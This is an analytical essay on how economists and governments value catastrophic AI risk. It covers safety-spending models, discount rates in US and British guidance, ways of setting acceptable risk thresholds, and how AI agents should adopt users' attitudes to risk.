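In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that society will develop AI anyway and asks how much it should pay to make the technology safer. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the average American produces in a year. How much of this to spend depends on whether the money would reduce the risk.

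In the baseline case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of the next decade. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Jones finds that society should then spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The table shows how this share changes as each assumption is varied on its own. The results for γ = 1 and γ = 3 aren't in the paper, but follow from its equations.

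| Change from the baseline | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
| --- | --- |
| None (γ = 2 over consumption) | 15.8% |
| γ = 1 | 18% |
| γ = 3 | 14% |
| Value of a statistical life of $5 million | 8.3% |
| Value of a statistical life of $15 million | 20.2% |
| Some weight on future generations | 29.5% |
| AI risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| AI risk of 2% | 23.2% |

Raising γ from 1 to 3 cut the acceptable risk from 33% to 2% in *The A.I. Dilemma*, but the same change makes little difference in Jones's model of safety spending. The benefit of safety spending is survival, and its value comes directly from the value of a statistical life. γ matters only because spending more on safety leaves people less to consume, so each further dollar reduces their wellbeing by more. An analyst with a limited budget for research into people's values should study γ for the deployment question and the value of a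 statistical life for the safety spending question.

To allow for uncertainty, Jones calculates the best level of spending for 10 million combinations of assumptions. The average is 8.1% of GDP. The best level is at least 1% in 65% of the cases and zero in 33%, mostly where the risk is small and spending does little to reduce it. The combinations include values of life from $5 million to $15 million, but γ, the discount rate of about 1% a year and the zero weight on future generations stay fixed. The spread of results therefore reflects uncertainty about the facts and about only one value judgment, the value of life.

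The zero weight strengthens Jones's argument because it shows that even people who care only about themselves have reason to pay for safety. The $10 million figure is harder to interpret. It comes from Americans' choices about risks that are usually far below 1%, but extinction would kill everyone everywhere. An analyst who values every life at $10 million adds a moral judgment about equality to a number based on American behaviour.

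Growiec and Prettner would expect people who recognise a greater extinction risk to become more impatient, and so less willing to pay for prevention. In Jones's model, doubling the risk instead raises optimal spending from 15.8% to 23.2% of GDP. The risk in Jones's model arises once, and people who survive it can expect a normal life. In Growiec and Prettner's model, the risk returns every year forever. If it is 10% a year, humanity can expect to last about another ten years, so preventing this year's catastrophe gains little. They make an exception for interventions that people believe will lower the risk in later years. Whether greater danger weakens the case for safety work therefore depends partly on whether the danger is temporary, which is a question of fact.

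### Preferences and consent

Like Jones's selfish baseline, Bostrom's model leaves out future generations, but in Bostrom's model this makes a risky launch easier to justify. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the model omits people's actual preferences, since many people care about what happens to humanity after they die. Häggström also guesses that the average person would not accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for a chance to live to 1,000.

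Häggström offers no survey to support this guess, but a small change to the simplified launch model shows that such preferences could greatly lower the acceptable risk. With ρ = 3% and γ = 0, suppose people value humanity's survival after their own death as much as the rest of their own life. Because a failed launch would take both from them, the acceptable risk falls from 44% to 28%. If they value humanity's survival ten times as much as the rest of their life, the acceptable risk falls to 7%. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* similarly concludes that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people should accept more.

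Bostrom suggests that people's concern for others who are alive now might roughly cancel out, since grandparents may want to delay the launch for their grandchildren's sake, while young people may want to hurry it for their parents and grandparents. That is plausible for love within families, but the wish for humanity to continue doesn't cancel out in this way, because it gives people of every age a reason to be careful.

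Bostrom has replied to similar criticism from other readers by saying that counting only existing people isn't necessarily the right view all things considered. He says it may be part of a more complex view, and that philosophers often work out what a position implies without endorsing it. He also points out that governments care far more about their current citizens than about people who might live thousands of years from now. On this account, the 97% figure is the risk below which a launch raises life expectancy, which doesn't mean that anyone should accept a risk that high.

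These replies are a fair defence of the calculation. But the point about governments uses observed behaviour to support what began as a moral stance, and it supports giving distant generations little weight, whereas the model gives them none. The difference matters because even a modest concern for humanity's survival can lower the acceptable risk considerably.

Häggström's other objection is that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". Häggström thinks that requiring everyone's agreement may go too far, since it would amount to a ban, but that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk. Better estimates of ρ and γ might help predict how people would vote, but they can't replace asking them. The omission is more noticeable because Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery, and a patient who would probably agree to an operation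 still has to be asked.

A majority vote would also not settle what may be done to the minority, and people have good reasons to vote differently. An 80-year-old may have little to lose from an early launch, while a healthy 20-year-old has time to wait for a safer one. Someone who cares about consent also has to make a value judgment about how large a majority is enough.

Reporting risks and benefits separately can leave more of these decisions to the public or its representatives. Gan (2026) does this in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, which models an AI company that divides its computing power between serving customers, safety research and building better systems. In one scenario, full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Doing safety research first cuts this to 8%, even on a pessimistic assumption about how productive the research is, and reduces the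 value customers get over five years by 13%. Gan doesn't convert the risk and the lost services into a common unit, so the model needs no value of a statistical life.

Some value judgments remain in how Gan measures the benefits. Gan values each month's services at the square root of their quality-adjusted quantity, so customers prefer a steady supply to an uneven one. The time horizon matters even more. Under the safer policy, customers lose 13% of the value of their services when it is measured over five years, but all of it when measured over two.

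## What uniform and mixed methods cost in government analysis

A researcher modelling AI can choose a discount rate or time horizon for a single paper, but a government needs values that thousands of officials can apply to railways, medicines and pollution limits. It also has to defend the results to people who lose out. American and British officials have each revised their discount rates since 2023, and each have drawn on more than one source.

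### Circular A-4

Circular A-4 is the US Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) guidance to federal agencies on comparing the costs and benefits of regulations. The 2003 version has two discount rates, a 3% rate based on government bonds and a 7% rate based on business investment, so both come from markets. According to the American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record*, the 3% rate represents society's time preference and the 7% rate is the average pre-tax return on private capital. A $1 million loss 100 years from now is worth $52,000 today at 3% and $1,150 at 7%.

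Xie notes in *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4* that in November 2023 OMB adopted a default discount rate of 2%, up from 1.7% in its draft. OMB derived the new rate from Treasury yields, an approach that Bergeson and Hutton describe as almost identical to the 2003 one with updated numbers. The revised circular also recommended income weights that favour poorer people, but OMB based these on separate estimates of η. An analyst can therefore use the 2% rate without asking what η it implies, and that η may differ from the one behind the weights.

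The new circular applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from January 2025, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2023). Early in 2025, Executive Order 14192 directed OMB to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version. EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* mentions experts who think the revocation conflicts with the Regulatory Right-to-Know Act. Agencies now use discount rates of 3% and 7% again, without the 2023 recommendations on income weights. OMB also updates a separate list of discount rates, but these don't apply to regulatory analysis (OMB 2026).

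### The Green Book

The Green Book is the British Treasury's guidance on public spending and regulation. Until 2003 its discount rate came from the return that money could earn in the private sector, and since then the Treasury has used a version of the Ramsey rule. *Discounting* (HM Treasury, 2026) explains the 3.5% rate that applied until this autumn. The Treasury then cut the rate to 3% after two economists reviewed it in *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026). The table compares the old rate with the one they recommended.

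| | Old value | Source | Review's value | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ρ | 0.5% | Judgment within a range of 0% to 1% | 0.5% | Limited evidence and expert opinion |
| η | 1 | The 2003 edition, despite later estimates of 1.3 and 1.5 | 1.25 | Newer British estimates and expert opinion |
| Growth | 2% | Past growth and forecasts | 1.5% | Past growth and forecasts |
| Economic disasters | – | – | −0.5% | Economic models |
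| Other risk | 1% | Allowance for catastrophes | 1% | Compromise between theory, markets and a survey |
| r | 3.5% | | 3% (rounded from 2.875%) | |

The old guidance added 1% for catastrophes to 0.5% for pure time preference and called the total "time preference".

The 0.5% has the weakest support. *Government discounting controversies* (Spackman, 2011) found no solid data on how much weight the public gives to the wellbeing of later generations. In one series of surveys, people's answers implied that saving one person today is as good as saving six in 25 years (a discount rate of 7.4% a year) or 45 in 100 years (3.9% a year). But a later study found that such answers depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. Spackman concluded that the debate rests mostly on anecdotes and the personal ethics of experts.

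Freeman and Groom also recommend a single η of 1.25 for two purposes, mainly for simplicity. The Treasury had been using 1 to discount the consumption of richer future people and 1.3 to weight the gains of people with different incomes today. At 1.25, an extra pound counts 2.4 times as much for someone with half the income. Using one value removes an apparent inconsistency, but Atkinson and colleagues found that people's attitudes to inequality today and inequality over time are only weakly related, so the public may not see the Treasury's two values as inconsistent.

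The review's version of the Ramsey rule gives 1.875% without the last 1%. Freeman and Groom then compared this with the inflation-adjusted yield on British government bonds (slightly over 2%), their own survey and other countries' guidance, and settled on 2%. They added 1% because most public projects pay off best when the economy is doing well and people need the money least.

The University of York (2026) reports that ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part. The discount rate also falls for later years. A $1 million loss in 100 years was worth about $51,000 today under the old schedule and would be worth $78,000 under the one Freeman and Groom recommend. The old guidance included an extra test that set pure time preference (ρ) to zero, which gave almost the same figure, $77,000. A slower growth forecast and several technical changes therefore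 raised the present value of a loss a century from now by about as much as dropping pure time preference would have.

### Costs of using a single method

No single method can estimate every parameter. Bond yields measure the return investors want for waiting, but not how much more $100 matters to a poor family than to a rich one in the same year. An agency that relies only on bond yields has to count every dollar equally, which is a judgment about inequality. If it takes η, the parameter that captures this difference, from another source, as OMB did in 2023, it is mixing methods.

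Using a single source can also spread one error to every parameter. Freeman and Groom think British bond yields were a poor guide for several years, partly because of quantitative easing, in which a central bank buys bonds and pushes their yields down. Suppose a government calibrates ρ and η to bond yields, as the EPA did, and uses the same η for income weights. If bond purchases lower the target rate from 2% to 1.5%, the EPA's η drops from 1.24 to 1.02. An extra dollar for someone with half the average income then counts 2.0 times as much as a dollar for the average person, down from 2.4 times, even though nobody's view of inequality has changed. If η had come from income tax rates instead, the error would have affected only the discount rate.

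Taking discount rates from market data can also hide moral disagreement. The 2025 order brought back rates that OMB had calculated more than twenty years earlier, so it didn't follow from new evidence about yields. It can still look like a technical correction, because both versions of Circular A-4 take their rates from markets. The change cut the present value of preventing a $1 million loss in 100 years from $138,000 to $52,000 or $1,150, depending on which of the old rates one uses. People who disagree about how much to spend on future generations can argue about which market return to use instead, without having to defend a view about future generations.

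Finally, a single method produces figures that look more exact than they are. Freeman and Groom's adjustment for risk would be about 0.5% based on a model of social welfare, but 1.9% based on financial markets. Added to the 2% base rate, these would make a $1 million loss in 100 years worth $85,000 or $22,000 today. A Treasury that used only one of these methods would not have known that the other gave such a different answer.

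Using several methods doesn't remove this problem if officials publish only the final number. The parameter ranges that Freeman and Groom consider plausible produce base rates from 0% to 3.1%. At 0% the $1 million loss counts in full, and at 3.1% it counts as about $46,000. They warn against taking the Ramsey rule too literally, but also recommend that officials stop testing other discount rates.

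### Costs of mixing methods

Mixing methods gives an official more room to pick a convenient combination of values. Suppose moral argument supports ρ = 0.1% and η = 2, behaviour suggests ρ = 3% and η = 1, and consumption grows by 1.3% a year.

| ρ | η | Method | r | Value today of a $1 million loss in 100 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1 | Mixed | 1.4% | $249,000 |
| 0.1% | 2 | Moral argument | 2.7% | $70,000 |
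| 3% | 1 | Behaviour | 4.3% | $15,000 |
| 3% | 2 | Mixed | 5.6% | $4,300 |

A measure that would prevent this loss at a cost of $100,000 fails under both uniform methods, but an official who likes it can get it approved by taking ρ from philosophers and η from consumers. A $10,000 measure passes under both uniform methods, but an official who dislikes it can block it with the opposite mixture. Either official could give a respectable reason for each parameter.

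Using one method throughout narrows the range of results here only because the method with the higher ρ has the lower η. If the figures from behaviour had been ρ = 3% and η = 2, and those from moral argument ρ = 0.1% and η = 1, the uniform methods would have given the extreme results and the mixtures the moderate ones. Relying on markets alone doesn't guarantee a narrow range either, since the two rates in the 2003 circular give values that differ by a factor of 45.

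A second problem is that agencies may produce results that nobody can compare. The old British guidance discounted health at 1.5% and everything else at 3.5%. The Treasury's reason was that an extra year of life, unlike extra money, doesn't lose value as people get richer, so the wealth term ηg shouldn't apply. A health benefit 30 years away kept 64% of its value, and a financial one kept 36%. One department could therefore approve a safety scheme by counting the years of life saved, while another rejected it after converting those years into a fixed sum of money and discounting that at 3.5%.

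Freeman and Groom would convert health into money and use one discount rate for everything. The money value of health would rise by perhaps 2% a year. At the old 3.5% rate, this makes almost no difference, because health still loses about 1.5% of its value each year. At the new 3% rate, it loses only about 1% a year and keeps 75% of its value after 30 years. A single rate would make departments easier to compare, but the results would depend heavily on how fast the value of health rises, which Freeman and Groom say needs more research. They also want to stop public bodies from setting their own rates. One participant in *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, a discussion published by York Health Economics Consortium, said it was unclear what NICE, which assesses treatments for the health service in England, bases its rate on.

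Mixing methods also makes double counting more likely. According to Freeman and Groom, the old 1% for catastrophic risk covered human extinction, individual deaths and the chance that a project becomes obsolete, in unknown proportions. An official who forecast that a computer system would be useless after 15 years and then discounted its benefits at 3.5% counted some of the obsolescence risk twice. Extinction risk can enter a model of AI twice in the same way. Freeman and Groom keep the 1% but give it a new meaning, and tell officials to include obsolescence in the forecast of benefits.

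A compromise between methods can also make the result harder to interpret. This hardly matters for the base rate, because the Ramsey rule and bond yields both give about 2%. But a risk adjustment of 1% is twice the welfare model's figure and about half the figure implied by market data. Freeman and Groom argue that a good welfare model should roughly explain market behaviour, so both figures are imperfect evidence about the same thing. That is a reasonable defence of the compromise if the gap comes from measurement error, but a middle figure doesn't resolve a disagreement about whether public policy should follow investors' attitudes to risk.

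### Remedies for an AI rule

Suppose a safety rule for AI would remove a 1% chance of a disaster that begins in 20 years and costs $100 billion a year forever. The expected loss is $1 billion a year. With growth of 1.3%, preventing that loss is worth $54 billion today at a discount rate of 1.4%, $22 billion at 2.7%, $10 billion at 4.3% and $6 billion at 5.6%.

One remedy is to report results for several complete sets of parameters, without mixing values from different sets. For this rule, the set based on moral argument gives benefits of $22 billion, and the set based on behaviour gives $10 billion. The choice of set doesn't matter if the rule costs $5 billion, but if it costs $15 billion, readers can see that the decision depends on a value judgment.

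Reporting whole sets is more informative if the analyst also varies the growth forecast. If the disaster stopped growth, the discount rate after year 20 would fall to 0.1% under the moral set and 3% under the behavioural one. Preventing the same yearly loss would then be worth about $590 billion and $14 billion respectively, excluding the lost growth. But no choice of values can correct a bad probability estimate. If the chance of disaster is actually 0.1%, all these figures are ten times too high.

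The old Green Book required a limited version of this remedy, in which officials repeated the calculation with ρ = 0 for projects lasting more than 50 years. Freeman and Groom would drop this test because they think a present value should express the Treasury's single best view of social welfare. They would instead show the undiscounted costs and benefits over time, so that people can discuss fairness separately. For the AI rule, this would show no expected benefit for 20 years and $1 billion a year after that. These figures make clear which generations would bear the loss, but their total is infinite, so they can't show how much to spend on preventing it.

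Another remedy is to fix the rule for choosing methods before anyone sees the results. Freeman and Groom propose something similar, with one schedule of rates and exceptions only with the Treasury's permission. One exception would give projects that protect society from severe shocks, such as pandemic preparation, a starting rate of 1.5%. Preventing a $1 million loss 100 years from now would then be worth $339,000 today, more than four times as much as under the standard schedule.

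These projects get the lower rate because they help most when society is poor. An AI safety rule might seem to qualify, but that reason wouldn't apply if an AI disaster struck after AI had made everyone much richer and still left them richer than people are today. Officials could therefore argue about which category the rule belongs in, and a lot of money would depend on the answer.

Much of an AI rule's effect might also fall outside the standard schedule. Freeman and Groom recommend a full welfare analysis for effects more than 125 years away and for very large projects that could change the economy's growth rate. Someone would have to choose ρ and η again for that analysis, knowing which rule was being evaluated. A rule about methods therefore needs to cover these cases in advance. It also has to last, but the 2023 version of Circular A-4 applied to proposed regulations for less than a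 year.

The remaining remedy is to let elected officials choose the values. Britain already does this in part, since Freeman and Groom only gave advice and ministers decided what to accept. HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)* also leaves objectives and policy decisions to others. Voters can remove ministers whose values they reject, which partly answers Nordhaus's complaint about social planners.

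But ministers can also choose values to get the results they want. The review lowered the rate mainly because of new evidence about growth and risk. According to Reuters' *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026), the Treasury announced the cut as part of a plan to boost investment and give transport and housing projects a "fairer hearing". These reasons are compatible, and an independent review had come first. Without one, a minister could choose the projects first and then set a rate that justifies them.

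Ministers also have a weak incentive to adopt a rule against rare and distant harms. The rule's costs arrive while they are in office, while the disaster in the example is at least 20 years away and will probably never happen. Most of the people it would harm can't vote yet. If ministers choose a discount rate for all policies before they know which AI rules it will affect, they have less opportunity to favour the present in a particular case, though they may still favour it in general.

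Ministers also need to know what they are choosing. Few will have a view on whether η should be 1 or 2, but they can decide whether to spend $15 billion on a rule that one set of values supports and another rejects. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, argue that every framework for analysing AI policy contains value choices, and that these should be visible, documented and open to challenge. They note that many policymakers now use commercial language models to interpret and even score AI bills, although the scores vary with the prompt and the model, and the values behind them are rarely visible. A minister who relies on such a score may be delegating the value judgment without knowing it.

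## How acceptable levels of AI risk are set

Ministers who don't want to choose between values of η can instead set a risk threshold, a level of risk above which nobody may develop or deploy an AI system. In Bostrom's and Jones's models, the analyst chooses ρ, γ and the value of a life, then calculates the acceptable risk. A threshold specifies the acceptable risk directly, so whoever sets it needs another source for the number.

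In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) reviewed the risk limits used in aviation, nuclear power, shipping and other dangerous industries. They found that regulators mainly set these limits by looking at the risks people already accept, copying another industry's limit, or comparing costs with benefits. Asking people what they would accept isn't one of the main methods, although regulators sometimes hold public consultations.

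### Limits inferred from accident records

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr, in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, argued that society reaches acceptable balances of benefit and harm through "trial, error and subsequent corrective steps". If so, accident statistics reveal how much risk people will accept for a given benefit. Starr compared death rates with benefits for miners and for activities such as driving, flying and using electricity. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, quote the main results:

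- People accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones.
- Acceptable risk rises with about the third power of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit may be eight times as dangerous.
- People seem to use the risk of dying from disease as a yardstick for other risks.

Otway and Cohen then repeated the analysis with the same data and got different formulas. Starr had treated a miner's whole wage as compensation for danger. After they subtracted $2 an hour as pay for ordinary work, risk rose roughly in proportion to the remaining pay rather than to its cube. In their best fits, risk rose with benefit to the power of 1.8 for voluntary activities and about 6 for involuntary ones, though the second estimate used only three data points. By these formulas, doubling the benefit would justify 3.5 times the risk for a voluntary activity and 64 times for an involuntary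 one. The two fitted lines also cross, so no single ratio separates voluntary from involuntary risks.

The benefits were just as uncertain. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year for each American, by estimating how much national income would fall without it. Otway and Cohen point out that the industry's output suggests at most $100. Under a third-power rule, a tenfold difference in benefit changes the acceptable risk by a factor of 1,000, which is as large as the whole gap between voluntary and involuntary risks. Someone who applied the rule to AI would have to put a value on everything AI might do, and would then cube the error. (Starr attached caveats to the formulas, and Otway and Cohen mostly blame later readers for treating them as laws.)

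For catastrophic AI risk, the assumption about trial and error is a bigger problem than the choice of exponent. Car makers and governments could make driving safer after people had died on the roads, but nobody could correct mistakes after human extinction. And because extinction has never happened, we can't infer from accident statistics how high a chance of it people would accept.

### Limits that people state

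In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and co-authors directly asked 76 people, recruited through the League of Women Voters in Oregon, how much risk was acceptable from 30 activities and technologies, including skiing, handguns and nuclear power. Some participants rated the risk of each item and others rated its benefit to society. Everyone then judged whether the current risk was acceptable, meaning that more safety wouldn't be worth what people would have to give up for it. If it wasn't acceptable, they said how many times safer the activity should be. For example, a technology with a risk rating of 50 that participants said should be five times safer would have an acceptable risk of 10.

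In half of their judgments, participants wanted more safety, so they didn't think that trial and error had already produced acceptable risks. Existing risks were largely unrelated to benefits. The levels of risk that participants considered acceptable did tend to rise with benefits, but the correlations were only moderate, at 0.42 among those who had rated risks and 0.31 among those who had rated benefits. This gives some support to Starr's idea that people tolerate more risk from more useful activities.

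*What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013 and did not find that support.

| | 1978 | 2013 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Should be safer | 50% | 26% |
| Acceptable now | 40% | 66% |
| Could be riskier | 10% | 8% |
| Correlation of acceptable risk with benefit | 0.31 and 0.42 | −0.12 and −0.19 (not statistically significant) |

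Fox-Glassman and Weber think demands for safety may have dropped mainly because many of the activities had become safer. The League's members may also have had stricter standards than the online group. Some answers are hard to understand as attitudes to risk. The 2013 participants wanted skiing to be 7 to 12 times safer but wanted almost no reduction in the risk from handguns, which they rated the most dangerous item on the list. The instructions gave legislation as an example of what should follow if a risk was too high, so the answers about handguns may partly reflect views on gun laws.

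Stated limits also depend on what people believe will happen. *Rating the Risks*, an earlier study of the same 30 items, reports that experts' ratings closely followed annual deaths, while the public's also reflected dread and the potential for disaster. Almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year was a disastrous one. The official Reactor Safety Study had estimated 3,300 immediate deaths from the worst credible accident. A person who demands a very strict limit on nuclear power may therefore be unusually cautious, or may have ordinary values but expect more deaths than others do.

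According to Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, people care about whether a risk is voluntary, as Starr emphasised, but also about how familiar it is, whether they can control it, how fairly it is shared and how well anyone understands it.

A survey on AI would have to separate the risk from the benefit. To test Häggström's guess that most people would not accept even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in exchange for a much longer life, researchers could state the risk and the lifespan and vary each one. If they asked only "What chance of an AI catastrophe would you accept?", respondents would make their own assumptions about the catastrophe and the benefits, and two people with the same values could give very different answers.

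### Limits copied from other industries

Most regulators seem to have copied their limits. Koessler and colleagues find that many use the same limit for an individual's risk of death, one in a million a year. According to Econlib, an economics website, this figure comes from the US Food and Drug Administration's search for a number that was essentially zero. If that is right, the figure did not come from weighing risk against benefit. It is also very strict, since the average person has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of dying in any given hour.

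Limits for accidents that kill many people vary far more. For 1,000 deaths, the highest acceptable yearly chance ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Britain uses the first figure for transporting dangerous substances, and Switzerland uses the second for tunnels and fixed installations. An AI regulator who copied an existing limit would still have to choose among numbers that differ by up to a factor of 100,000.

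The meaning of a risk limit also depends on its unit. American aviation rules allow a failure that prevents safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. If airlines fly 50 million hours a year, that permits one such failure every 20 years on average. To apply the figure to AI, a regulator would have to decide what corresponds to an hour of flight, and running one copy of a model for an hour is very different from running every copy for an hour.

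Narrower categories of risk also need stricter limits. The US once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers in a rocket launch (debris, toxic gas and blast), then replaced these limits with a single one of 100 in a million for all three combined. If an AI regulator applied that single limit separately to biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control, it would permit three times the total risk it intended.

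### Capability thresholds

At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, which they could define by model capabilities, risk estimates or other means. Koessler and colleagues found that companies had mostly defined thresholds by capability. Anthropic's policy, for example, matched particular capabilities to particular safety measures. The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also has developers define risk tiers by capability, and lets them add risk estimates.

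A capability threshold is easier to apply than a risk threshold because testers can measure what a model does more reliably than they can estimate the chance of a disaster. But it still implies a judgment about acceptable risk. Suppose a company releases a model that raises the chance of a biological attack by 0.01 percentage points, and such an attack would kill a million people. The release would cause 100 expected deaths, or a $1 billion loss in a cost-benefit analysis that values a life at $10 million. The company would be accepting that expected loss even if its policy referred only to the model's skill at biology.

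Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, use these risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions about particular models. They don't want risk thresholds to decide anything automatically yet, because estimates of AI risk are unreliable and a company that wants to release a model has a reason to produce a low one. They consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set the risk thresholds.

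They also think copying another industry's risk tolerance may not work for AI, because no other industry has comparable benefits. That leaves cost-benefit analysis, which few regulators have used systematically. Shipping regulators came close by calculating how much benefit aviation provides for each death and applying the same ratio to ships. The regulators measured benefit by companies' revenue, which would miss much of the value of a scientific discovery made with AI.

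### When a borrowed limit contradicts the cost-benefit test

A government could easily copy a risk limit of one in a million a year from another industry and also value each life at $10 million, as Jones does. The value today of removing all the risk the limit permits is the yearly chance times the number of deaths times $10 million. The table shows this value for one year of risk.

| Permitted yearly chance | Accident that kills 1,000 people | Catastrophe that kills all 340 million people in a country |
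| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 billion | 10 cents | $34,000 |
| 1 in a million | $10,000 | $3.4 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 million | $340 billion |

Suppose an AI system that controls chemical plants has a yearly chance of just under 1 in 10,000 of causing an accident that kills 1,000 people. Meeting the one-in-a-million limit would cost $50 million a year and prevent about 0.1 deaths a year, a benefit worth about $1 million. The spending is required under the limit but fails the cost-benefit test, because the government would pay about $500 million for each life saved.

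Now suppose another system has a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing all 340 million people. It meets the limit, so the developer doesn't have to do anything more. But if another $1 billion a year would halve the risk, under the cost-benefit test the developer should spend it, because the reduction is worth $1.7 billion. By that test, the limit is too lax for this system and about 50 times too strict for the first.

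British regulators partly avoid this by using two limits. Above the higher one, a risk is unacceptable whatever it costs to reduce. Between the two, an operator has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. With limits of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, the operator of the chemical plants could probably stop before spending the $50 million. Two limits don't help with the second system, whose risk is already at the lower one. The government could set a much lower limit for catastrophes that kill more people, but would then need a way to decide how much lower.

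A limit that fails the cost-benefit test isn't necessarily wrong. The New Republic's *Your Money or Your Life* describes studies that derive the value of a life from the extra pay of American workers in dangerous jobs, about $61 a year for a one in 100,000 risk of death. Those workers were paid for the risk and could look for another job. People living near a chemical plant may be neither paid for the risk nor able to move away, and a government might want to protect them even at a cost of $500 million per life saved. That decision would add a judgment about consent or fairness that the $10 million figure doesn't include, and the government should explain why the judgment applies to the plant and not to other dangers on which it spends much less.

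### A monthly ceiling on catastrophe

Gan limits the risk of catastrophe without first putting a price on it. The idea comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which suggests capping the existential risk from each leading AI company at, for example, 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors. That adds up to about 11% over a year, more than 100,000 times the yearly chance that Britain accepts for a dangerous-goods accident with 1,000 deaths.

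So the 1% can't have come from copying safety rules in other industries. It seems strict only compared with the group's forecast of a 75% chance of catastrophe within 18 months if development goes at full speed.

Gan's own risk ceiling is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, or 4.9% in total. Gan based it on how long the leading country can delay without losing its lead. A rival would need about a year to catch up if the leaders stopped, and a company that slows down just enough to meet this ceiling finishes exactly a year late. The ceiling therefore depends mostly on a judgment about competition and hardly at all on what risk the public would accept.

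Oddly, this way of setting the ceiling lowers the acceptable risk when AI is forecast to be less dangerous, even if nobody has become less tolerant of risk. Gan notes that a lower forecast would scale down the hazard and the matching ceiling together, so if full-speed development had a 10% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the total ceiling would be about 0.4% a month, 13 times smaller.

A monthly ceiling also gives weak protection over a longer period. If the risk stayed at 4.9% a month for the 30 months that development may take, the total chance of catastrophe would be 77%, slightly higher than at full speed. The policies Gan simulates have a much lower total risk because their monthly risk is below the ceiling most of the time. A cap on risk over the whole period would give a firmer guarantee and let a company accept a riskier month in exchange for several safer ones.

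As well as a value of a statistical life, Gan's approach does without γ over years of life and a discount rate on future lives. (It still discounts AI services at 3% a year.) But the ceiling can't choose between policies that both respect it. If safety research is as productive as Gan's central assumption, two such policies compare as follows:

| | Chance of catastrophe | Loss of AI services over five years |
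| --- | --- | --- |
| Least costly policy | 8% | 4.1% |
| More cautious policy | 2% | 13% |

If a catastrophe would kill everyone, the more cautious policy cuts each person's risk of death by six percentage points. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $600,000 a person. The $10 million figure comes from choices about tiny risks and isn't reliable at this scale, but even a tenth of it would probably justify the lost services. A regulator who looked only at the ceiling would have no reason to prefer the more cautious policy.

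Gan makes another value judgment by defining a guarantee in terms of the worst case, which is a form of caution much like a high γ. Both promises, the ceiling and the deadline, have to hold for every level of research productivity that the regulator can't rule out, however unlikely. If the regulator can't rule out a level 31% below the central assumption, customers lose 13% of their services when the more cautious policy is used to keep both promises. The loss falls to 4.1% if the regulator can rule out everything below the central assumption. An analyst who weighted each possibility by its probability might accept a small chance of breaking the ceiling to reduce that loss.

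### Risk attitudes inside AI agents

A limit on releasing AI systems doesn't settle which risks they should take once people are using them. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, consider AI agents, which carry out complex tasks for users with little supervision. Their example is a choice between a popular restaurant that takes no reservations and a mediocre one that is sure to have a table. Two people can agree on how good each restaurant is and on the chance of getting in, and still choose differently because one is more willing to risk missing dinner.

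An agent's attitude to risk determines the highest chance of failure it will accept. Suppose the popular restaurant is 2.2 times as good as the other one, and missing dinner is worth nothing. An agent that goes by the average outcome will try the popular restaurant if the chance of missing dinner is below about 55%, while an agent that follows Buchak's theory with r(p) = p² will try it only if that chance is below about 33%.

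Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish two roles for an AI agent. A proxy represents its user and should copy the user's attitude to risk. An off-the-shelf tool is meant to produce good results, so its developer should fix the attitude or allow only a narrow range. They compare these roles with human professions. A personal assistant mostly works out with the client how to act, while a lawyer must also follow the profession's rules. Their approach is a kind of mixed elicitation in which the source of the risk attitude depends on the agent's role.

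The developer of a proxy agent needs evidence about its user's attitude to risk. The agent could ask users to describe themselves, watch what they do, use data about similar people, or offer hypothetical gambles. According to Clatterbuck and colleagues, hypothetical choices don't predict actual ones, and the results are inconsistent when the gambles are presented differently. So a short questionnaire about lotteries, though it would be the easiest method to build into a product, could give the agent the wrong attitude to risk.

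Watching users has a different drawback, because their choices reflect their beliefs as well as their values. Fox-Glassman and Weber describe earlier research in which people took more risks in some areas of life than in others, largely because they perceived the risks or benefits differently. Someone who always drives because they think flying is dangerous may not be especially cautious. An agent that copied the behaviour would keep booking long car journeys, while an agent that knew the accident statistics and copied only the user's caution would book a flight. To copy only the caution, the agent has to separate beliefs from values, and many combinations of the two would explain the same choices.

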